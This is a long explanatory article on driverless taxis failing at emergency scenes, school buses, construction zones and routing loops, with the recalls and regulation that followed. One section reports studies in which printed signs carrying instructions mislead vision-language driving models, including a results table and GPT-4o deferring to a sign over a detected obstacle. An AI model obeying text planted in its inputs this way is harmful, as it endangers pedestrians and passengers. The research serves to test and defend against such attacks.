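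By mid-2026, emergency service leaders in several cities thought the problem was growing. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* reports that they told regulators the driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding". They complained of cars that froze on active roads, broke traffic laws and failed to interpret basic safety markers.

The available numbers don't show whether driverless cars are getting better or worse at handling emergency scenes. Austin's public dashboard lists 248 incidents since 2023, but these include collisions, near misses and stalls as well as ignored police directions, and the city does not verify the reports. Waymo's fleet also grew by about half between February and November 2026, which would produce more incidents even if each car behaved as well as before.

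Still, crews who meet the cars every week are in a good position to notice when their behavior changes. A software update can make one behavior worse while improving the average, as Cruise's January 2023 release did with articulated buses. Waymo says incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to SFist's summary of a CNN investigation. That is surely true, but most rides never go near an emergency, so the useful figure would be the share of emergency scenes that the cars got through without causing trouble. Waymo has not published that figure.

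These problems can be much worse in crowded emergencies. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance and blocked several fire trucks, including one bound for the electrical substation where the blackout began. Officials called Waymo 31 times, according to *Mid-Summer News* in Phil & Junko on AV Safety, a newsletter by Koopman and Junko Yoshida. Waymo gave the city an embedded contact for the following Fourth of July, but problems continued, according to the newsletter.

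### What an emergency scene demands

Suppose a driver turns a corner and finds smoke, a hose across the street and a fire engine parked at an odd angle. A fire explains all three, so the driver doesn't need to work out each one separately. Any one of them alone would be weak evidence of a fire, because fire engines also park outside supermarkets, smoke comes from barbecues, and people use hoses to wash sidewalks.

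Clues that would each leave a fire unlikely can together make one probable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of an active fire on a given block are 1 to 10,000. A stationary fire engine with its lights on is perhaps 100 times as likely to appear on a block with a fire as on one without. For a hose across the street the ratio might be 50, and for heavy smoke 20. Seeing only the engine raises the odds of a fire to 1 to 100, which is hardly enough to justify a detour. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, seeing all three raises the odds to 10 to 1. Software that checks each clue against its own threshold could therefore drive on where software that combines them would turn around.

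A driver who recognizes a fire also knows where not to stop. On July 14, 2023, a Cruise car stopped outside a burning apartment building at Post and Larkin and blocked both places where the fire truck could raise its ladder. Three weeks later, a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, so firefighters had to walk around it with a full hose. A car has to infer from what firefighters are there to do that they will soon need the empty space around them. A better object detector would not have helped, because the space a ladder needs contains no object to detect.

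This takes mainly practical and social commonsense, and current systems may have some of it. Waymo's vision-language model can recognize a burning vehicle, and in principle it could also infer that the car should keep clear of the ladder. It would have to do so within seconds, and the planner would have to give that inference enough weight. No public information shows whether this happened in any of the 2026 incidents.

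Operators can also keep cars away without any of this understanding by drawing a geofence, a boundary that closes an area on the map the cars use. Austin's officials expect companies to draw one about 1,000 feet around a major emergency, or roughly three downtown blocks in every direction. On March 1 the geofence came late, and Patterson said it was much smaller than expected.

A geofence would probably have prevented the worst of that night if Waymo had set it up in time, since one of the cars was on its way to collect a passenger close to the shooting. But someone has to notice the emergency, tell the company and define the area, and on Nueces Street there were only about eight minutes between the first call and the blocked ambulance. A geofence also doesn't help cars already inside it get out of an ambulance's way. It is a sensible precaution, like keeping cars off roads that are likely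 to flood, but a driverless car will still sometimes be the first vehicle to reach a fire.

### The NHTSA letter

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to every developer of driverless systems that the agency had documented cars driving directly into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency", the term Koopman applied to the Cruise dragging. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

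This is right for the fleet as a whole. An individual driver might pass an active fire or a serious crash only a few times a year, but several thousand taxis working in big cities will come across one every day. The distinction also affects what counts as a repair, because a company can fix edge cases one by one, while a functional insufficiency calls for a change to the design.

The letter also treats delay as a safety problem. A five-minute ambulance delay caused by a stopped taxi does not appear in crash statistics, however badly the patient does.

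The letter was mild in legal terms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it is not binding, names no company and sets no performance standard. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) adds that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, as it often does in similar cases, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish anyone. Waymo declined to comment. Since 2025, NHTSA has been removing rules that hold up driverless cars, but it also announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on national competency standards for them.

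Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings, which NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. Neither the agency nor the companies seem to have published the proposed solutions. Axios wrote that the two options were better technology or more remote staff who can quickly get a car out of the way.

Zoox did announce a repair. On June 20, one of its empty robotaxis drove into a Las Vegas fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not yet marked with cones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that the car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped and received guidance from a remote worker. Eight days after Morrison's letter, Zoox filed a recall for all the affected software, which was on 105 vehicles. NHTSA's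 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

Human drivers also enter thick smoke, sometimes with terrible results, so the first part of the Las Vegas incident was not especially inhuman. Detecting smoke is a worthwhile improvement, but smoke is only one clue to a fire. A car that can detect it might still drive into a scene where the smoke has cleared but firefighters are still working.

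### Fines and citations

Morrison's letter points out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can face fines and even jail. These penalties show that lawmakers consider this a real problem among human drivers too, but they don't show how common it is. For a long time it was unclear whom police should cite when a car had no driver.

California has now adopted rules that let police issue citations to the companies, according to SFist. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that another rule penalizes a company if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit seems far too generous. Of the San Francisco cases from 2023 for which Mission Local gives a time, only one came close to it, when a Cruise car stood beside a fire engine for about half an hour. The eight-minute blockage of the station on Powell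 Street would not bring a penalty, although a fire can spread through an apartment in less time.

Los Angeles officials reportedly support a bill to penalize robotaxis that obstruct traffic or emergency crews. Austin has fewer options because a 2017 Texas law bars cities from making their own rules for driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department can suspend or revoke a company's authorization, and Austin is looking for a clearer way to issue citations.

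### The traffic break and the hand signals

Freeway police sometimes hold back hundreds of drivers at once with a traffic break, in which patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that a crew can work on the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering one soon after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break but slowed down and stayed behind the police, reasoning that an officer swerving around with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race".

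In early November 2026, a driverless Waymo came upon stopped traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, where the highway patrol was clearing debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually fell back into line. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways shortly afterward, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, treats the incident as a cause of the ban.

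The car evidently detected the patrol cars, since it was trying to go around them. A planner that considers only positions and speeds would treat a few slow vehicles with a gap beside them as something to overtake, much like the double-parked van. The car failed to recognize that the officers were slowing everyone on purpose. Almost any human driver would have stayed behind them, including one who, like Hogan, had never seen the maneuver before. Hogan applied general knowledge about police to a new situation and got it right, which fits the definition of commonsense unusually well. The car's mistake was also potentially dangerous, since people working on the road ahead would have assumed that no traffic was coming.

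A geofence would not have helped, because officers improvise traffic breaks and the blockade moves along the road. The highway patrol also said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

Later that month, Waymo filed the recall for police hand signals. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car may stop for the officer but then enter the intersection without permission, according to NHTSA's description in Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

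The software probably treated the instruction as valid only while the officer was visible. If so, the car correctly interpreted the gesture, which sounds like the difficult part, but failed at the much simpler task of continuing to follow it when the officer was out of view. A human driver told to wait would keep waiting if a bus passed in front of the officer.

Waymo finished installing an update on November 6, before it filed the recall. An engineer could fix the original case with a rule that the last instruction stands until the officer gives a new one. But officers also leave when their shift ends, and a car with only that rule would then wait at a green light indefinitely. A person can usually tell from context whether the officer has left or is just out of sight. Waymo has not published how its update makes that distinction.

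The published defect also covers only cars that start moving too soon, so it doesn't cover the cars in Austin that stayed still while police and firefighters waved them forward.

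## Traffic cones on the hood, endless circling and other ways the cars get stuck

The Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin had stopped without hitting anyone, but then they stayed there. In the summer of 2023, San Francisco activists learned to cause much the same problem on purpose by putting a traffic cone on a car's hood.

### The Week of Cone

The activist group Safe Street Rebel objected to companies using San Francisco as a testing ground. Its members looked for an empty robotaxi, ran into the street and set a cone on the hood. The car flashed orange lights and did not move, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The group did this dozens of times. Fortune (2023) reports that the campaign became known as the "Week of Cone" in July, shortly before state regulators were due to vote on letting Cruise and Waymo expand.

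A Mission Local reporter went out with the activists one night and saw them stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes. Company staff could reach a coned car in as little as ten minutes. KION reports that the car stayed stuck until a technician reset it, but KQED's account suggests that anyone could free it by removing the cone. If KION is right, the software could not detect that the cone was gone. Waymo called the protest "vandalism". Neither company would tell KQED why a cone disabled its cars.

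The software may have had a general rule against moving with an unknown object on the car, in which case a suitcase would also have stopped it. Or it may have classified the object as a traffic cone standing in the road directly ahead and treated the lane as closed. The car could not have steered around that cone, because the cone moved with it. The second explanation would be an error of understanding, much like that of the Tesla that responded to traffic lights on the back of a truck.

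A general rule that a car should stop when something is on its hood is easy to defend. The object may block a sensor, or slide off at 30 mph in front of a cyclist. It may also be a person, as when the Nissan carried the woman on 5th Street. After that crash, Koopman proposed that a car should not move until everyone's location is certain, which might well have kept a car with a cone on its hood still too.

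A human driver would also stop, but could then get out, put the cone on the sidewalk and leave, which might take twenty seconds. The robotaxi has no hands, so even if it had understood cones and protesters perfectly, it would have had poor options, such as braking hard to shake the cone off. The car or a remote assistant could have asked a passerby for help through the speaker. But the activists were mostly exploiting the absence of a person on board, and better software would only partly make up for that.

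### Stopping as the default

Researchers who had worked on self-driving cars at Nissan studied videos of such cars making mistakes on the road. They wrote in The Conversation that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. The cause could be as minor as a slightly misplaced cone or another driver slow to enter a four-way stop. People usually resolve such situations with a wave, a tap on the horn or a glance.

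Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. The car may then fail to drive normally when it is safe to. Wan's research used open-source data, so it doesn't directly explain what Cruise's or Waymo's cars did.

Stopping is still a sensible default, because a needless stop on a quiet street does little harm. It does much more harm in front of a fire engine, or when many cars stop at once, as they did in San Francisco's blackout, which Fortune (2025) describes, and again on July 4, 2026. Human drivers get confused too, but the same problem doesn't usually confuse all of them on the same night.

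A car that reliably stops also gives strangers some control over it. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a Waymo and asked its passenger for her phone number. The car was right not to drive into them, and a human driver probably would not have either. But a human might have backed away, and the men could not have been as sure what a human would do.

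Waymo has since made its cars less passive. In WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a company representative explains that overly passive cars become disruptive and that road rules can conflict, such as when a delivery truck blocks a street with a double yellow line. The cars now go around the truck. A more assertive car gets stuck less often but has more chances to make the wrong move, as the Waymo on Interstate 280 did when it edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars instead of waiting.

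### Signs that mislead the software

The activists needed no technical knowledge to stop cars with a cone. Computer security researchers have instead tried to mislead the cars with altered road signs. In the older research, a printed pattern on a stop sign prevents the recognition software from detecting the sign, although a person can still read it.

These attacks worked well on academic software, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried them on four consumer car models from best-selling brands, none of them driverless, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure toward altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, car and attack, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both against the same model's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared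 with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. Three of the four models stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and kept it there after the researchers hid the sign for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign only has to work once. If the software made ten independent checks for a sign, an attack that hid the sign on 90% of checks would hide it on all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign that was detected on 10% of checks would be detected at least once 65% of the time. Real checks are not independent, so the true gap would be smaller.

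Memory doesn't explain the results for the four cars very well, though. The attacks fooled only one model, which had this kind of memory, and never fooled the one model without it.

Vision-language models have a different weakness. Because they can read, they may follow instructions that somebody has printed and put in front of them. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. In one test, the models chose a car's next action from photographs of real streets. In another, a small robotic car in a hallway faced a second one that blocked its way and carried a printed sign telling it to go. The table shows how often each model chose the action the attacker wanted.

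| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic car | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Small robotic car | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |

In a flight simulator, a drone that had always chosen the safer of two roofs landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs after researchers put a sign there that they had refined with a computer search. Simpler signs sometimes didn't work, and in two examples GPT-4o correctly kept a car stopped for pedestrians.

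GPT-4o's explanations for its choices are more revealing than the success rates. In the hallway, it identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had detected the obstacle and had the relevant physical knowledge, but it gave the sign an authority that no person would give the same words on the back of a stopped truck.

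The weakness has not gone away since GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text cut the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) covers a contest to mislead driving models and found that text drawn into the camera images still misled them. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long, which is perhaps the closest counterpart to the traffic cone on the hood.

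Cars can't solve this by ignoring all text, because they need to read detour signs and the boards that road workers hold up. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "turn right" sign, which might direct the car around a roadblock, point to a parking lot, or be a trick to send the car off a cliff. They tested seven models on tasks in which a sign conflicted with the user's instructions. The models often ignored signs, and those with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones.

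The proposed remedy separates describing the scene from deciding whether to trust a sign. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The results are good, but the main tests used image editing and household robots, so they may not carry over to a car driving at 40 mph.

None of these experiments used a deployed driverless taxi. A sign with an instruction to drive into something would probably fail on a Waymo, because lidar would still detect the obstacle and the separate check on every path should reject the move. A sign that falsely indicates a need to stop or turn around seems more likely to work, because the car already stops or turns around when its confidence is low.

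### Circling, honking and the cul-de-sac

In the best-known cases of circling, the cars got stuck without anyone tricking them. On December 9, 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, took a Waymo to the Phoenix airport. The car circled a parking lot eight times, according to *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025). A support agent spoke to Johns over the speakers and tried to make the car pull over, but had no way to drive it.

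Waymo told the Los Angeles Times, in *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025), that the delay was about five minutes and that it had fixed the glitch. Johns caught the flight. In Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy*, the company said the agent had started maneuvers that helped, but did not answer when asked whether the update fixed the problem only at that location. The Autopian doubts that Johns was really trapped, because a button in the car would have ended the ride. Johns's spokesperson told Ars Technica that Johns had not known about the button at first.

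The agent called the problem a "routing issue". Waymo has not given details, but two programs could produce such a loop between them. The routing software picks the roads, and the planner controls the next few seconds of driving. If the route leads to an exit that the planner considers blocked, the planner drives past it, and the routing software sends the car around the lot and back to the same exit. Both programs would be working as intended, but neither would take account of the previous lap. A human taxi driver might miss the exit once, but would hardly miss it eight times. Still, the car apparently steered and avoided obstacles normally, so the episode is poor evidence of how well it understands the road.

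Starting on July 28, 2024, Waymo cars returning to a San Francisco parking lot at night honked at one another and woke the neighbors, often around 4 a.m. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* quotes the company's explanation that it had recently added a feature to honk when another car reversed too close, and "didn't quite anticipate" how often this would happen in its own lots. In NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, Waymo's product director, Vishay Nihalani, explains that honking is meant to prevent collisions with distracted human drivers. In the lot, the other car had no driver to alert. The feature lacked practical knowledge of what a horn is for, though Waymo could supply most of it with a rule against honking at its own cars.

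The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that the first repair stopped the honking only inside the lot. On the first night, several cars missed the lot, got backed up in a nearby cul-de-sac and honked there. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its fleet. A few days later, a line of cars formed on the street outside the lot. One reversed, so the next one honked and reversed as well, and this continued down the line.

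In December 2025, two empty Waymos touched while turning on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked a third. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that staff had to drive them away manually. Human drivers also bump into each other on narrow streets, but they can usually agree on who should back up.

In the spring of 2026, empty Waymos began repeatedly driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, then turning around and leaving. One resident told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. Waymo blamed "routing behavior" and said it had worked with its fleet partner to address it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. The cars handled the dead end correctly, and Waymo positions empty cars near expected demand, so the fault probably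 lay in the software that tells them where to wait.

Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) reports that a neon child-safety figure a resident put in the road caused a jam of Waymos trying to turn around. A person would have guessed that the residents wanted the cars to go away. But the jam also depended on more cars arriving, and the fleet software could have prevented that by treating the street as closed.

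### Whether anything notices a loop

These loops suggest that no part of the system detects when its actions are achieving nothing, though the Phoenix ride only partly supports this. In FOX LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*, the agent tells Johns, "I received notification that your car might be experiencing some routing issue". If that notification was automatic, some software had detected the problem but could not change what the car was doing, so a person had to act on it.

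In Atlanta there may have been no problem for an individual car to detect. A car that enters a dead end once has only made a slightly pointless trip. Residents watching the street noticed the repeated visits, but in the cars' data the pattern appears only in the records of the whole fleet.

Having people on board doesn't always help either. In 2021, up to 50 Waymos a day were turning around at the end of 15th Avenue in San Francisco (Crowe, 2021, *Why Waymo's cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*). All of these test cars were supposed to have a safety driver. Waymo said that street closures forced every vehicle there to make a U-turn, which explains the turns but not why so many of its cars went there. The safety drivers must have noticed, but their job was to prevent crashes, not to choose routes. A cab driver stops going in circles partly because it wastes the driver's own time and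 fuel.

Programs can detect a lack of progress too. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system for robots, includes a check that by default reports a failure if the robot has not moved half a meter in ten seconds. That check would detect a car stopped by a cone but not one circling a parking lot, which keeps moving. A better check would measure whether the car is getting closer to its destination, or count how often it passes the same point. With a rule to pull over and request help on the third pass, Johns's car would have stopped after about two laps.

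Such a rule would cause some false alarms, since a car may circle the block deliberately while it waits for a late passenger. The software would have to distinguish these laps from unintended ones, which is usually simple in a taxi because the system records whether the car is waiting for a passenger or carrying one. Detecting most loops therefore doesn't require anything like human understanding.

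A driverless car can be hard to free once it gets stuck. In May 2021, traffic cones repeatedly confused a Waymo in Arizona, and Crowe notes that the car then moved away several times from people trying to help.

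## School buses and closed freeways: whether software recalls fix the problem

A driverless car that stops too readily gets in other people's way, so Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and emergency vehicles. In the fall of 2025, this feature caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive past it while children were getting on or off.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the left side. While the lights are flashing, drivers must stop and wait, in both directions on most roads. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove off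 along the other side, past the extended stop sign.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

### Why the stopped cars drove on

In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. The feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles was older and had not caused this problem before.

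The fault needed both the new prediction method and the planner's ranking of priorities. A car would detect the bus's lights or stop arm and stop, or begin to. While it waited, the new prediction method sometimes caused the ADS to classify the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped, so the car drove on. Waymo has not published what the new method predicted, but the most likely error is that it predicted the bus would pull out.

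The software's perception and first decision were therefore correct. Each feature also makes sense on its own, since a car blocking a city bus that is trying to leave a stop should move. But the driver of a school bus with its arm out is stopping traffic so that children can cross the road, not waiting for a gap. The software lacked this practical commonsense or failed to apply it.

Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a year, according to an estimate based on a national survey in which bus drivers count the passes they see on a single day. Most of those drivers are presumably in a hurry or not paying attention. A human driver is unlikely to stop, see the stop arm, and then drive on to help the bus.

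### The passes after the November fix

Waymo's monitoring caught a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22 and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on October 30 the company decided to release a fix before the next regular update. It updated the cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between September 25 and November 14, and knew of no collisions.

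The Austin school district's count conflicts with those dates, which suggest that the repair worked. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

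Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three passes after November 17, by which time every car had the update. More followed in December and January, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, and another on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding.

Waymo also tested its cars with real buses. An article in the Oregon Legislature's records quotes an official who provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Afterward, the official said, "they had another two or three violations." A parking-lot test can show whether a car detects the lights and arm on each model of bus, but it is less likely to reproduce the traffic that led the ADS to classify the car as in the way.

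At least one later pass had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a car passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information about the bus. So the change of priority may have worked as designed while cars passed buses for other reasons. For the other later passes, the public record doesn't establish whether the old fault was still present.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. If the agency finds the fix inadequate, it can demand a new or wider recall.

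Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. At the earlier rate of twelve citations in seven weeks, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and more as the fleet grew. Unless enforcement changed, the cars have probably improved a lot. But the improvement came more than four months after Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place.

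During those months the district asked Waymo to stop driving at pickup and drop-off times, and the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman lists other precautions Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Keeping the cars off some streets for a few hours each school day would have restricted its service much less than the limits it later accepted for floods and freeways.

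Koopman also estimates that the cars broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. A comparison with the national survey is more favorable to Waymo. Forty million passes in a little over three trillion miles is about one every 80,000 miles. At 1.5 passes a week, Waymo's cars would match that rate if they drove 120,000 miles a week in Austin, which is a plausible 6% of the fleet's total. Both estimates are shaky because they depend on the cars' mileage in the city and the number of unrecorded passes. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas the reports from Atlanta depended on somebody noticing.

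### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars responded to closures.

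On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police also chased a Waymo that month as it sped through a construction zone with a couple on board. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and in June it filed recall 26E035 for 3,871 vehicles.

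The filing attributes the errors to a failure to recognize the zones, a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix entries look like the first kind, because the cars did not recognize the closure signs. The Bay Area entries could be either. US guidelines let crews space cones up to 130 feet apart along a closed lane on a 65 mph road, which is more than eight car lengths. A planner that checks only for obstacles might even choose the lane beyond the cones, because the risk of hitting another vehicle is lowest in a lane with no traffic. A human driver would assume the lane is empty because people are working farther along it.

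In its first filing with NHTSA, on June 17, Waymo promised better software but didn't describe it. In an amended filing on July 2, Waymo said it had begun updating cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better and give them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also added ways to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one anyway.

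This repair was broader than the one for school buses. Slowing down is a particularly sensible part of it because it reduces the danger even after the car has made the mistake.

But eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo installed another update, meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a crew had marked with cones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* places the closures near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. By Rivers's account, the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break did so the next day.

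California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and on November 19 it filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 of its vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and there was no final remedy by the end of the month. Claims Journal reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the cars entering these zones.

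Cars entered closed lanes again after each of Waymo's three attempted repairs: seven after the April measures, eight after the June update and three after the November update. The known entries averaged about one every two weeks between the launch of freeway rides and May 18, and about the same between June 25 and November 9. The record shows no clear improvement, although the fleet grew in the meantime and some of the cars that entered in the fall had the sixth-generation ADS, which the June recall didn't cover.

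Human drivers also end up in closed lanes, and drunk or distracted ones hit work zones so often that highway crews park trucks with crash cushions behind workers. But a sober driver would seldom steer between cones at speed, and seven separate drivers would be unlikely to do it in one metropolitan area on one day. TNW argues that the cars weren't ready for freeways, where construction is routine, and the record since June supports that view.

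### What the companies repaired, and how

The table lists the recalls of Cruise's and Waymo's driving software. Where a company did not publish a cause, the table gives the most likely one.

| Recall | Trigger | Cause | Type of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2022 (80 vehicles) | Crash with a Prius during a left turn | Wrong prediction that the Prius would turn | Changed prediction; temporary limits on left turns |
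| Cruise, April 2023 (300) | Car ran into an articulated bus | Predicted the rear section from the hidden front | Changed prediction |
| Cruise, November 2023 (950) | Car dragged a pedestrian | Logged a side impact, so pulled over | Changed rule for what to do after a collision |
| Cruise, August 2024 (about 1,200) | Cars braked hard and other drivers hit them from behind | Braking out of proportion to the hazard | Software updates, details unpublished |
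| Waymo, February 2024 (444) | Two cars hit a towed pickup | Wrong prediction of its path | Software update, details unpublished |
| Waymo, June 2024 (672) | Car hit a utility pole | Low damage score and no hard edge on the map | Changed priority; map limits |
| Waymo, May 2025 (1,212) | Cars hit gates and chains | Poor detection or wrong response | Software update, details unpublished |
| Waymo, December 2025 (3,067) | Cars passed stopped school buses | Getting out of the way ranked above staying stopped | Changed priority |
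| Waymo, May 2026 (3,791) | Flood swept a car away | Car slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where cars drive; later, better detection |
| Waymo, June 2026 (3,871) | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Missed the zones or ranked other hazards above them | Better recognition; changed priority; new rule to slow down |
| Waymo, November 2026 (4,488) | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Failed to recognize and avoid them | Limits on where cars drive |
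| Waymo, November 2026 (4,488) | Collision after something hid a police officer from view | Car stopped following the officer's instruction | Software update, details unpublished |

A "software update" may contain a retrained network, a new rule or a different ranking of existing goals, and the companies seldom say which. Waymo probably had to retrain its perception system to recognize flood water and construction zones better, because that system learns from data, but the company has not confirmed this. Waymo explained its school bus fix more clearly than is usual.

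The difference helps predict whether a repair will last. A retrained network may handle similar scenes that were not in its new training data, but engineers must test it to find out how far this extends. A written rule is easier to check but covers only what its author thought of. A changed priority applies wherever the two goals conflict, including where the old order was right. Limits on where cars drive work immediately, even if nobody understands the fault, but the company must know where the hazard will be.

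The repairs that seem to have worked mostly concern single objects. Waymo had driven about seven million miles without a human driver when two of its cars hit the towed pickup, and it has driven more than 260 million since. At one such encounter per seven million miles, the fleet should have met dozens more pickups like that one, yet no similar collision has led to another recall. A rate based on one encounter is unreliable, but the repair probably worked.

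Failures involving floods, closed lanes and school buses have been harder to fix than collisions with utility poles. A utility pole looks much the same everywhere, and the right response is always to avoid it. A crew may close a lane with cones, barrels, signs or a patrol car, and the right response depends on the traffic and on how far away the closure is. Fixing the version that caused one incident therefore leaves many others. These recalls also came when the fleet was much larger, so any remaining fault had more chances to cause an incident.

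### Repairs and upgrades that cause new faults

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and within days of a software upgrade reaching most of the fleet, they began to behave dangerously around school buses. Waymo says the fault responsible was new. Koopman had suggested that the fault might be new before the cause was widely known, and argued that this would undermine safety claims based on mileage, because the cars drove the earlier miles with different software.

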